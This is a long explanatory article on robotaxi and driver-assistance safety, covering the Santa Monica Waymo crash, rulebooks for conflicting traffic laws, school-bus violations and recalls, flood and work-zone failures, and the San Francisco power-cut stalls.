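If the car leaves 1.5 metres between its side and the parked vehicles, a person walking at 5 km/h takes 1.08 seconds to cross the gap, and the car may travel at up to 36 km/h. A child running at 10 km/h takes 0.54 seconds, which cuts the car's top speed to 12.5 km/h. Moving the car one metre further out raises that limit to 28 km/h, so moving over can protect the child as much as slowing down a lot. These limits hold only if the software detects the pedestrian at once.

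*ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of driving software, illustrates how a little extra warning can help prevent collisions. It places an object in the car's path at varying times before the car would reach it. Braking at up to 8 m/s² could not prevent a collision in 22 to 28 per cent of cases with half a second's warning, but it could prevent every collision with any of the longer warnings tested.

No city would accept robotaxis that slowed to 12.5 km/h past every parked car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore let the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not dart into the road. That assumption is reasonable on a main road at three in the morning, but not outside a primary school at half past eight. RSS can account for the difference if someone sets the limits on what a hidden person might do to vary with the place and conditions.

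### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026, at about 8.30 a.m., a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The robotaxi, a Jaguar I-Pace with nobody inside, had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school, then turned left into 24th Street and driven north. The weather was clear and the road dry.

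Five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth, walked towards its front, and crossed quickly between it and the tall sport utility vehicle ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked, but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. The robotaxi stopped almost immediately. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the robotaxi to the side of the road. The girl had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

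The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, although the street was still in a school zone. A 15 mph stretch had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. FOX 2 Detroit's *Waymo vehicle hits child in Santa Monica* reported that a city ordinance limits speed to 15 mph in school zones when children are present, and that this raised questions about the robotaxi's speed. The NTSB's account indicates that 17 mph was legal where the crash happened, but it doesn't give the robotaxi's speed in the 15 mph stretch.

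Police said the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from an on-duty crossing guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened a defect investigation five days after the crash, adds that other children and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

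Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its vehicle detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It said a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the figures are right, the robotaxi's reactions probably spared her a worse injury.

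### How to model an attentive driver

Waymo did not name the model in its statement, but the description fits its NIEON model, which represents a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. A conflict here is a situation that will end in a collision unless someone acts.

The model first needs a starting point for the driver's reaction time. In a laboratory, reaction time starts when a light comes on, but traffic seldom offers such a clear signal. In Waymo's model, described in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), it starts with the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected, such as a head appearing beyond a bumper. Evidence then builds up until the modelled driver brakes, or brakes and steers, and a simulation gives the speed of any impact.

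*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo uses this model as a pass mark. The company sorts simulated emergencies into groups by type of conflict and type of road user, and its software must do at least as well as the model in each group, though not in every case. The standard is demanding in some ways, since no real driver watches the road all the time. The simulation also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best, whereas a human has to pick one.

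Waymo's software has done well by this measure. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) simulated 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes. The modelled attentive driver removed 84 per cent of the risk of serious injury, and Waymo's software removed 93 per cent. All four researchers worked for Waymo, and they chose both the driver model and the test.

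In June 2026 Waymo announced a successor, the Reference Driver or ReD, developed with the Delft University of Technology. It uses active inference, in which a simulated driver keeps predicting how the scene will develop and acts to steer it towards preferred outcomes. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compares this approach with human drivers. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. In the harder of two scenarios, about a tenth of the humans crashed without visibly reacting, perhaps because they were distracted, and the model did not reproduce this.

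### Should the robotaxi have been going slower?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on autonomous vehicle safety, objects that Waymo's comparison starts too late. He argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful and competent driver would have seen the school, the children and the stopped cars, and slowed down before any child appeared. Children ordinarily step out from between cars at drop-off time. He makes the same complaint about a crash six days earlier, when a Zoox robotaxi hit the opening door of a parked car and the company called contact unavoidable. If someone had just parked, a careful driver might have moved over. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

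The design of the model supports his objection. Kusano and colleagues restrict their tests to emergencies set off by someone else's surprising action. Scanlon and colleagues separate avoiding a conflict from responding to one, and measure only the response. In Waymo's comparison, the imaginary human therefore reaches the same place at the same 17 mph. The result shows that the robotaxi reacted faster than a person would have, but it can't show that a careful person would have been driving that fast.

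Waymo's own figures suggest that the robotaxi would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had braked from the same point at 15 mph, the limit that applied 12 metres earlier, instead of 17 mph. At a constant rate of braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than the 15² = 225 needed to stop from 15 mph. The modelled human, who slowed only from 17 to 14 mph, would have needed to be travelling at about 10 mph to stop in time. This is a rough calculation from rounded speeds, and it assumes that each car would have been in the same place when the girl came into view.

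It is harder to say whether a careful driver would have been doing 15 mph, or 10. Koopman does not give a speed, and he acknowledges that outsiders don't know how much the robotaxi had already adapted to the scene. It was going 8 mph below the limit, which might reflect caution, or it might only have been still speeding up after the turn. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

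A fairer comparison would start when the robotaxi turned into 24th Street and let the modelled driver choose a speed. That requires data on the way careful people drive past schools at drop-off time, which companies could collect with the sensors they already have. Meanwhile, a planner could apply the 15 mph limit for as long as it detects children or a queue of cars near a school, instead of ending it at the sign. Driving a 200-metre street at 15 mph instead of 25 adds about 12 seconds.

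NHTSA is investigating whether the robotaxi "exercised appropriate caution" given the time, the school and the children, and how Waymo intends its vehicles to behave in and around school zones. The NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause, and its account was still preliminary in September 2026. The press had reported no further findings from either agency by December.

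## Must the car always obey traffic law?

The Santa Monica robotaxi was driving below the posted speed limit when it hit the girl, but the posted limit is only part of the law on speed. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model text that American states adapt, also forbids driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent" given "actual and potential hazards". It defines a legal following distance in much the same way. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) points out that engineers have to put numbers on these phrases and on "reasonable care".

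Traffic rules also conflict and have exceptions. The code forbids stopping in a junction, except when a driver must do so to avoid other traffic. It lists specific duties towards pedestrians, but also requires drivers to take due care not to hit one, regardless of the rest of the chapter. Courts have added exceptions, such as accepting the need to save someone from harm as a defence for speeding. An engineer told to make the car "obey the law" still has to decide what each rule requires and which rule takes priority when two conflict.

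### A parked van and a solid line

Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a van that is parked with two wheels on the pavement and takes up one metre of a 3.5-metre lane. A solid line separates the lane from oncoming traffic. British law lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, but suppose the local law has no such exception. The robotaxi is 2.1 metres wide, and its makers want it to leave a metre beside the van in case a door opens, which it can't do without crossing the line.

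*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving taxis, handled conflicts between rules. Each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A rulebook ranks the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some higher-ranked rule.

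The table adapts one of their examples to the van. The road is clear, so no path causes a collision.

| Path | Stuck behind the van (1 = yes) | Metres over the line | Metres short of the 1 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cross the line slightly | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Swing wide | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

The choice depends entirely on the ranking.

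| Rules, highest first | Path chosen |
|---|---|
| No collision, don't get stuck, keep the gap, stay behind the line | Cross the line slightly |
| No collision, don't get stuck, stay behind the line, keep the gap | Squeeze past inside the lane |
| No collision, stay behind the line, keep the gap, don't get stuck | Wait |

Censi and colleagues tried the first two orders on the planner for their test car, a Renault Zoe, and got the same two manoeuvres. A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked. If it doesn't rank the gap against the line, the first two answers are both allowed, but swinging wide is not, because crossing slightly is better on one score and no worse on the others. A regulator could therefore fix only the priorities it cares about and leave the rest to manufacturers. Censi and colleagues want national or global rules, made after public debate, to set the priorities that concern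 safety and liability.

The scores matter as much as the order, because the car will sometimes have to break a rule. If a speed rule recorded only whether the car was over the limit, it would not make a car that had to speed keep the excess small. In one of their suggested versions, Censi and colleagues multiply the time over the limit by the size of the excess.

A drawback of strict ranking is that no improvement on a lower rule can make up for even a tiny loss on a higher one. Suppose an oncoming car makes it unsafe to cross the line for eight seconds, and the engineers score "don't get stuck" in seconds of delay. Under the first order, the robotaxi would squeeze past the van with 40 centimetres to spare rather than wait, even if the wait were only one second. To avoid this, engineers could count a delay only after, say, half a minute. Censi and colleagues also let engineers give two rules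 equal rank and add their scores together, but then someone has to choose weights, as in an ordinary cost function.

In 2019 nuTonomy's working software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the law in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen ranked groups, including "do not scare farm animals".

### Breaking the code only to avoid a collision

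D'Amato and colleagues, a group from Ford and Stanford that includes Chris Gerdes, think the law already ranks the car's duties. The car must first maintain its duty of care to all road users, then actively avoid harm, then follow the traffic code. If a bicycle swerves in front of the car and nothing is coming the other way, the car may cross a double yellow line to avoid it. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that this may violate the traffic code but doesn't break the law, because the car did what was necessary to avoid a collision and endangered nobody else.

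Speeding to keep up with other traffic has no such defence, however common it is. D'Amato and colleagues also argue that strict compliance lets elected officials keep some control over how the vehicles drive. When a city lowers a speed limit, human drivers may ignore it, but a fleet programmed to obey will slow down at once.

On this view the robotaxi should probably wait behind the van, because it can avoid a collision by stopping and so can't claim necessity. The passengers and everyone queuing behind would find that absurd, since most human drivers would check the road and go round. But the strict view gives lawmakers a reason to write an exception like the British one, which is public and applies to every company. If each company decides for itself which lines its cars may cross, outsiders can't tell how far the exceptions extend.

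Others would give the car some of the leeway human drivers get. MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018), a post from an American law journal, reports that Britain's law reformers asked that year about three cases in which an automated vehicle might break a rule: mounting the kerb, exceeding the speed limit and edging through a crowd of pedestrians. For speed, the post describes a tolerance like the one British police generally apply, 10 per cent plus 2 mph, so that automated vehicles would drive more like other vehicles.

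That would allow 35 mph in a 30 mph zone, and a car at 35 mph carries 36 per cent more energy into a collision. Police tolerate slight speeding partly because speedometers and human attention are imperfect, but software can hold a speed almost exactly. A fleet programmed to use the whole tolerance would in effect have a higher speed limit. The case for edging through pedestrians is stronger, because anyone could trap a car that never does it by standing in front of it. The car would still need to move too slowly to hurt anybody.

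### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

The law on school buses, by contrast, is clear. When a bus shows its flashing red lights or extends its stop arm, drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo vehicle with nobody at the controls pulled out of a side street in Atlanta, facing the right side of a stopped school bus. The bus's lights were flashing, and its stop arm and front crossing arm were extended. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the vehicle stopped at first. It then turned right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left in front of it, close to children who were getting off, and drove away along the full length of its left side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it very likely that there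 had been similar incidents.

Waymo vehicles had committed school bus safety violations, most of them in Austin. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district eventually documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools documented six. In a letter quoted by GovTech, the Austin district wrote that one Waymo vehicle drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

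In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the failure to programming that told its vehicles not to impede "priority vehicles", a group that includes public buses and school buses. A vehicle that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path, so the rule against impeding a bus in effect outranked the rule to stay stopped for a school bus.

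The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do, and with the new predictions it began to classify the car as blocking school buses. A bad ranking can therefore be harmless for months, until a change elsewhere in the software brings the two rules into conflict. Engineers who tested only the new prediction software might have found that it worked well.

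Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company sent a correction to every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November. It formally recalled the 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, more than three weeks after finishing the update. It reported 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

Austin's school district told NHTSA that five more violations had occurred in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district asked Waymo to keep its vehicles away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could show the problem was solved. NHTSA asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request, saying its vehicles now handled school buses better than human drivers.

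### The violation of 12 January 2026

The Austin violation, in which a remote agent gave a Waymo vehicle the wrong answer about a school bus's signals, happened two months after the update. At about 7.55 a.m., the empty vehicle was travelling east on East Oltorf Street. A bus on the other side of the undivided road had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the Waymo vehicle was the first to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

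While the vehicle waited for the agent's answer, another car passed in the next lane. After the agent answered, the vehicle drove past the bus, and a car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers. Two days later, another Waymo vehicle was involved in an incident with an Austin bus on a special-needs route.

The fault behind Waymo's recall does not appear to explain the first of these, because the vehicle stopped and stayed there until a person wrongly told it that the signals were off. The software may have given the rule "stay stopped while the signals are active" the right priority. The rule failed because the software accepted a wrong answer about whether the signals were active. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

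An agent who wrongly says that a stopped school bus is active delays the vehicle for perhaps a minute, but the opposite mistake may lead the vehicle to hit a child. A safer planner could therefore treat the bus as active whenever there is doubt, and require clear camera evidence as well as a human answer before moving.

### Did the recall work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In the filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and places "a majority" of them after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. It has kept the total confidential. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A recall query can lead to a demand for a new or wider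 recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but citations are a poor measure of violations. Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that most of the reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relies on chance witnesses. Schools were also closed for much of the summer, so there were fewer school buses to pass.

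Waymo and Koopman disagree about how the vehicles compare with human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record of passing school buses was perhaps ten times worse. Settling this would require counting how often the vehicles meet a stopped school bus, as well as how often they pass one illegally. If a fleet meets *n* stopped buses without a violation, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true violation rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the vehicles fail less than once in a thousand encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 consecutive encounters without a failure, all on the same software.

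The case shows the strengths and limits of a software update as a remedy. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days, which no carmaker could do with a faulty brake part. But an earlier update had triggered the fault almost as widely. The new update also corrected only one reason for passing a school bus. A vehicle can also do so because it fails to recognise the bus, misreads the lights or gets bad advice. A regulator should therefore define the remedy as a maximum rate of illegal passes across the fleet, not as a change to a particular piece of code. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo favours more discussion of how recalls should apply to software that companies keep updating.

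Until the figures exist, limiting where and when the vehicles run is the surest protection. Waymo could have kept its cars off school bus routes in Austin for two or three hours on school days without new software, though it would have lost some fares.

### Tesla's rolling stops and red lights

Tesla deliberately programmed its cars to break a traffic law, whereas Waymo did not intend its vehicles to pass school buses. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software is a Level 2 system, so the owner is legally the driver. From 2020, a test version could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph, but only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars in early 2022 and disabled the feature with a software update.

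Many people roll through empty junctions, and the conditions in which the rolling-stop feature operated made a crash unlikely. But the feature only saved a few seconds, so the necessity defence could not cover it. It also relied on the cameras to detect everyone nearby, and drivers are required to stop completely so that they have time to notice a person they missed.

That violation was easy to remove because it was an explicit setting. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas that may be harder to resolve. The agency had 58 reports of cars breaking traffic law while using the software, including running red lights and driving into lanes for oncoming traffic. The reports involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

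A network trained on human driving, like Tesla's, can pick up drivers' bad habits. The reports alone don't show that this happened, because a bystander can't tell a car that has learned to jump red lights from one whose cameras missed the signal. If the car did learn the habit, engineers can't turn it off with a setting. They must retrain the network or add a separate check for red lights.

### Who gets the ticket?

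Traffic law traditionally punishes the driver, and a robotaxi has none. Cassandra Burke Robertson, a law professor, said in The Daily's *Why are self-driving cars exempt from traffic tickets in San Francisco* that the law had yet to catch up with vehicles already on the road. San Francisco police could ticket a driverless car for bad parking, because a parking ticket goes to the owner, but not for a moving violation, because that ticket had to go to a human driver.

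California's new rules allow police to cite autonomous vehicles, California Insider reported. An officer who sees a violation can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. In Austin, the school district sent Waymo $300 tickets for passing its buses. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes the company behind the vehicle responsible for how it drives, and regulators can fine that company or suspend its authorisation.

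Fines of this size mean little to a large company. If Austin had ticketed all 19 violations, the fines would have totaled $5,700. Fines seem to work much better on human drivers. Koopman reports that only about 2 per cent of the drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras offend again, although one person meets far fewer school buses than a fleet does.

He suggests a system similar to the points system under which human drivers can lose their licences. Every vehicle in a fleet runs the same software, so a violation by one is evidence of how the others would behave, and enough points would force the company to stop operating or to avoid the places where the violations occur. The threshold could not be the same as for human drivers, because Waymo's fleet was covering two million miles a week, about what an average American drives in 150 years, and even an excellent driver would collect some points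 over that distance. Regulators would have to count violations per mile or, for school buses, per encounter, which they can do only if companies have to report the encounters that went well too.

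## What should the car do when it meets conditions it cannot handle?

Traffic law gives detailed rules for school buses and red lights, but little guidance for a flooded road or a junction where firefighters have laid hoses across both lanes. A human driver slows down, looks for a way round and perhaps asks somebody. An autonomous vehicle needs software to detect the problem and then choose a response, and vehicles in service have failed at both steps.

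### How the software detects its own limits

The simplest method is an explicit check against the operational design domain (ODD). The software compares the car's position with a map of permitted roads, and compares rainfall, light and visibility with set limits. Engineers can test this check easily, but it covers only conditions that somebody listed and the car can measure, so a rainfall limit would miss flooding from a burst water main in dry weather.

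Another method uses the confidence scores from object recognition. The planner can slow the car when the best label for something in the lane scores only 40 per cent. But neural networks can give high scores to things quite unlike their training data. A network that has learned only "dry road" and "wet road" has to classify a flood as one of the two, and may label it "wet road" with 95 per cent confidence. Engineers can partly correct for this by training several networks separately and comparing their outputs, which tend to agree on familiar scenes and differ on strange ones.

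Disagreement between sensors is a third warning sign. Still water can reflect laser pulses away from the car like a mirror, so lidar may show a hole in the road where the camera shows a smooth surface. The conflict is a reason for caution, even though neither reading proves that the road is flooded.

All these methods need a threshold for raising an alarm. Waymo's cars drive 6 million miles a week, so one false alarm every 1,000 miles would make them slow or stop unnecessarily 6,000 times a week, sometimes in fast traffic. A less sensitive threshold would reduce that number, but the cars would also miss more real hazards.

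### Where is it safe to stop?

Once the software has detected a problem, it has five main options.

| Response | Works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Speed is the main danger, as in fog | The danger hardly depends on speed, as in deep water |
| Take another route | The car detects the problem early | The car has passed the last turning |
| Request remote assistance | The car can wait safely for a reply | The network is down or the staff are busy |
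| Pull over | There is an empty kerb or shoulder within reach | Moving is itself dangerous |
| Stop in lane | Traffic is slow and going on would be worse | Other people need the lane, or can't see the car in time |

Pulling over sounds harmless, but in 2023 a robotaxi from the company Cruise did it with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

A car that stops in its lane can be hit from behind, even though it can no longer run into anyone itself. On a 65 mph freeway, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 114 metres to stop. If a bend or a lorry hides the stopped robotaxi until the driver is closer than that, the driver can avoid a crash only by changing lanes.

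Stopping on a railway crossing is about the worst thing the car can do. American crossings with lights or gates may give only 20 seconds' warning of a train, so a car that waits on the tracks for a remote agent may be hit before the agent replies. The planner should keep the car off the tracks until there is room on the far side. If a fault develops halfway across, the car should finish crossing, even if a sensor has failed. A car that stops at a fire is unlikely to be in a crash, but it may block the fire engine or park on the hose.

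The rules for Level 4 vehicles allow some bad stops. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. If a vehicle waiting for remote assistance pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs in Level 3, which relies on a human to take over. His test needs a time limit to be workable, because human drivers also hesitate for a few seconds at a confusing junction, but few would sit there for two minutes.

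### Water on a 40 mph road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove in. The flood carried it into Salado Creek, and recovering the vehicle took days, according to Electrek (2026). Another flood incident had occurred in the city about two weeks earlier.

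The software had detected the hazard but responded wrongly, so better sensors would not necessarily have helped. Slowing down makes sense in fog because it shortens the stopping distance, but in a flood the depth of the water matters far more than the speed of the car. A two-tonne car with a floor area of eight square metres will float once the water is about 25 centimetres above its floor, if little leaks in, and its tyres lose their grip before that. Cameras and lidar can't easily measure the depth of muddy water, so the planner has to select a response without that measurement.

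Waymo said the defect occurred only on "higher speed roadways" and did not explain why the software treated them differently. One plausible reason is that stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end collision. If so, the planner gave too much weight to a real danger. Even gentle braking, at 4 m/s², stops a car travelling at 40 mph in 40 metres.

The company recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its first remedy was to narrow the ODD, using weather controls and map changes to keep vehicles off faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. It did this on the day of the incident, long before engineers could have written and tested new driving software. But the restriction only works where somebody has anticipated the flood, so a vehicle that met an unexpected one on a fast road could still have driven in. Waymo said in its 6 May filing that it was still developing the final remedy, and it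 gave no completion date.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. By the following May, its vehicles had driven into freeway work zones at least 13 times, as the company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six vehicles in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned construction. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo attributed the Bay Area incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both.

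These faults need different repairs. A car that misses a closure sign needs better recognition, or a list of planned closures before it sets off. If the car recognises the cones but drives between them to get away from another hazard, engineers have to change its priorities, as they did after the school bus violations. Waymo did not say how many of the seven Bay Area vehicles made each mistake, so outsiders can't tell which repair mattered more.

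The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and the new software addressed both faults. It recognized work zones better and ranked them higher relative to other hazards. It also slowed the vehicle whenever it detected that the vehicle might be in a work zone, a sensible precaution because the software doesn't have to be certain. Waymo added better information about planned closures and more scope for remote assistance. It started the update on 16 June and finished by 29 June. Freeway rides began to return on 25 June, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

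The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers reported that Waymo's next recall filing listed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none involving a collision or injury. On 6 November, a Waymo vehicle also tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

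California's freeway ban followed. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesman as saying that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. According to Potter, to get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its vehicles reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no timetable. The November recall covers the whole fleet, and at the end of the month Waymo was still working on a remedy.

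The summer update may have helped despite the eleven incidents in six weeks, since the vehicles could have passed many more closures safely than they did in the spring. As with school buses, only a count of encounters under each version of the software would show whether it helped.

A second recall on the same day involved a collision that occurred after something temporarily blocked a Waymo vehicle's view of the officer directing it at a junction, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver told to wait would keep waiting if a bus blocked the view. Software that relies too heavily on what its sensors detect at that moment can drop the instruction when the officer is hidden, so engineers have to make the instruction persist until someone cancels it. Waymo had completed this update on 6 November, before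 it filed the recall.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its vehicles to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, the company reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the vehicles sometimes stopped and sent a request for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the vehicles waited in the road.

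Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, a figure that city officials took from Waymo's data. If Waymo had only about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported, some must have stopped more than once, and accounts that describe these stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis can't be right.

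It was cautious and reasonable for a single vehicle to ask for confirmation. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. They failed because a power cut affects every vehicle in the area at once.

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each reach a dark signal every three minutes and request confirmation at one signal in ten. That makes about 33 requests a minute. If 25 agents can each answer one a minute, the queue grows until 250 vehicles, a quarter of the fleet, are standing still. The other 750 then send 25 requests a minute, which the agents can handle. If the vehicles asked at only one signal in fifteen, they would send about 22 requests a minute and the agents could keep up. The real situation was worse in one respect, because stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Smith points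 out that an operator may then have to free particular vehicles in a particular order, which is difficult if its system treats each one separately.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He is right that the cars did what their makers intended, but the makers had also chosen to write software that made a car wait in the road for an answer, however long it took.

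Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its vehicles to pull over and park. It can now notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that vehicles can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without contacting a human agent. This should prevent the same backlog, but it also means that no person checks some crossings that the software would previously have referred to an agent.

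The notification also has to reach the vehicles. Axios reported that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, and warned that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block rescuers after an earthquake or a fire. A vehicle therefore needs a default that works without a connection. For example, it could wait up to 20 seconds for a reply. If none came, it could treat the junction as a four-way stop if its sensors showed a clear gap, and otherwise leave the traffic lane and park. Any fleet whose vehicles share software and remote staff has this weakness, including the large Chinese ones.

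### Ambulances and fire engines

The stalled vehicles slowed traffic, and at least three of them directly hindered emergency services, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account by San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA) of a city hearing in March 2026. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, a delay that can be fatal, and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative had told state regulators in January that there were a "small number of instances".

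The Voice of San Francisco reported that the city's emergency staff called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Towing crews and others had to retrieve more than 60 vehicles by hand. Firefighters or police moved two of these.

Driverless cars have also obstructed emergency crews when there was no power cut. The day before the hearing, a Waymo vehicle blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). In a letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency named no companies or incidents, so the letter doesn't show how common the problem is or which company has the worst record.

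NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", the ISO 21448 term for a weakness that involves no malfunction. It also rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are edge cases. That seems right, because a large city has fires and ambulance calls every day, and developers have known about them from the start.

San Francisco's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" notices directly into its software, but Waymo would not commit to this at the hearing. California's new rules on emergency zones now cover much of what the departments requested. The city also wants operators to answer the phone promptly and to collect their own vehicles so that firefighters don't have to deal with them. Since July 2026, state law has required operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. Officials also asked for figures, including how long the stalled vehicles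 had obstructed traffic, but Waymo declined to provide them.

A notice can keep vehicles out of a fire scene, but it doesn't help a vehicle that is already there when the fire starts, or one that an ambulance comes up behind on a narrow street. Those vehicles have to move, perhaps by reversing, crossing a solid line or pulling onto the pavement, so stopping is the wrong default for them. In the opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) proposes requiring manufacturers to list the situations in which ordinary driving rules conflict with emergency directions and to demonstrate what their vehicles do in each. NHTSA has begun work on federal performance standards for automated vehicles, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, and such a demonstration would fit well in them. For example, an inspector could park an ambulance behind the car, turn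 on the siren and time how long the car takes to get out of the way.

### Why edge cases never run out

An edge case is a rare situation that the designers did not foresee or did not adequately test for. Developers look for edge cases in three main ways.

Engineers start by searching recordings from the road for moments when a car braked hard, requested help or mispredicted another driver's movement. They then replay each scene with new software to see whether it does better. Recordings are realistic, but they include only situations that have already occurred.

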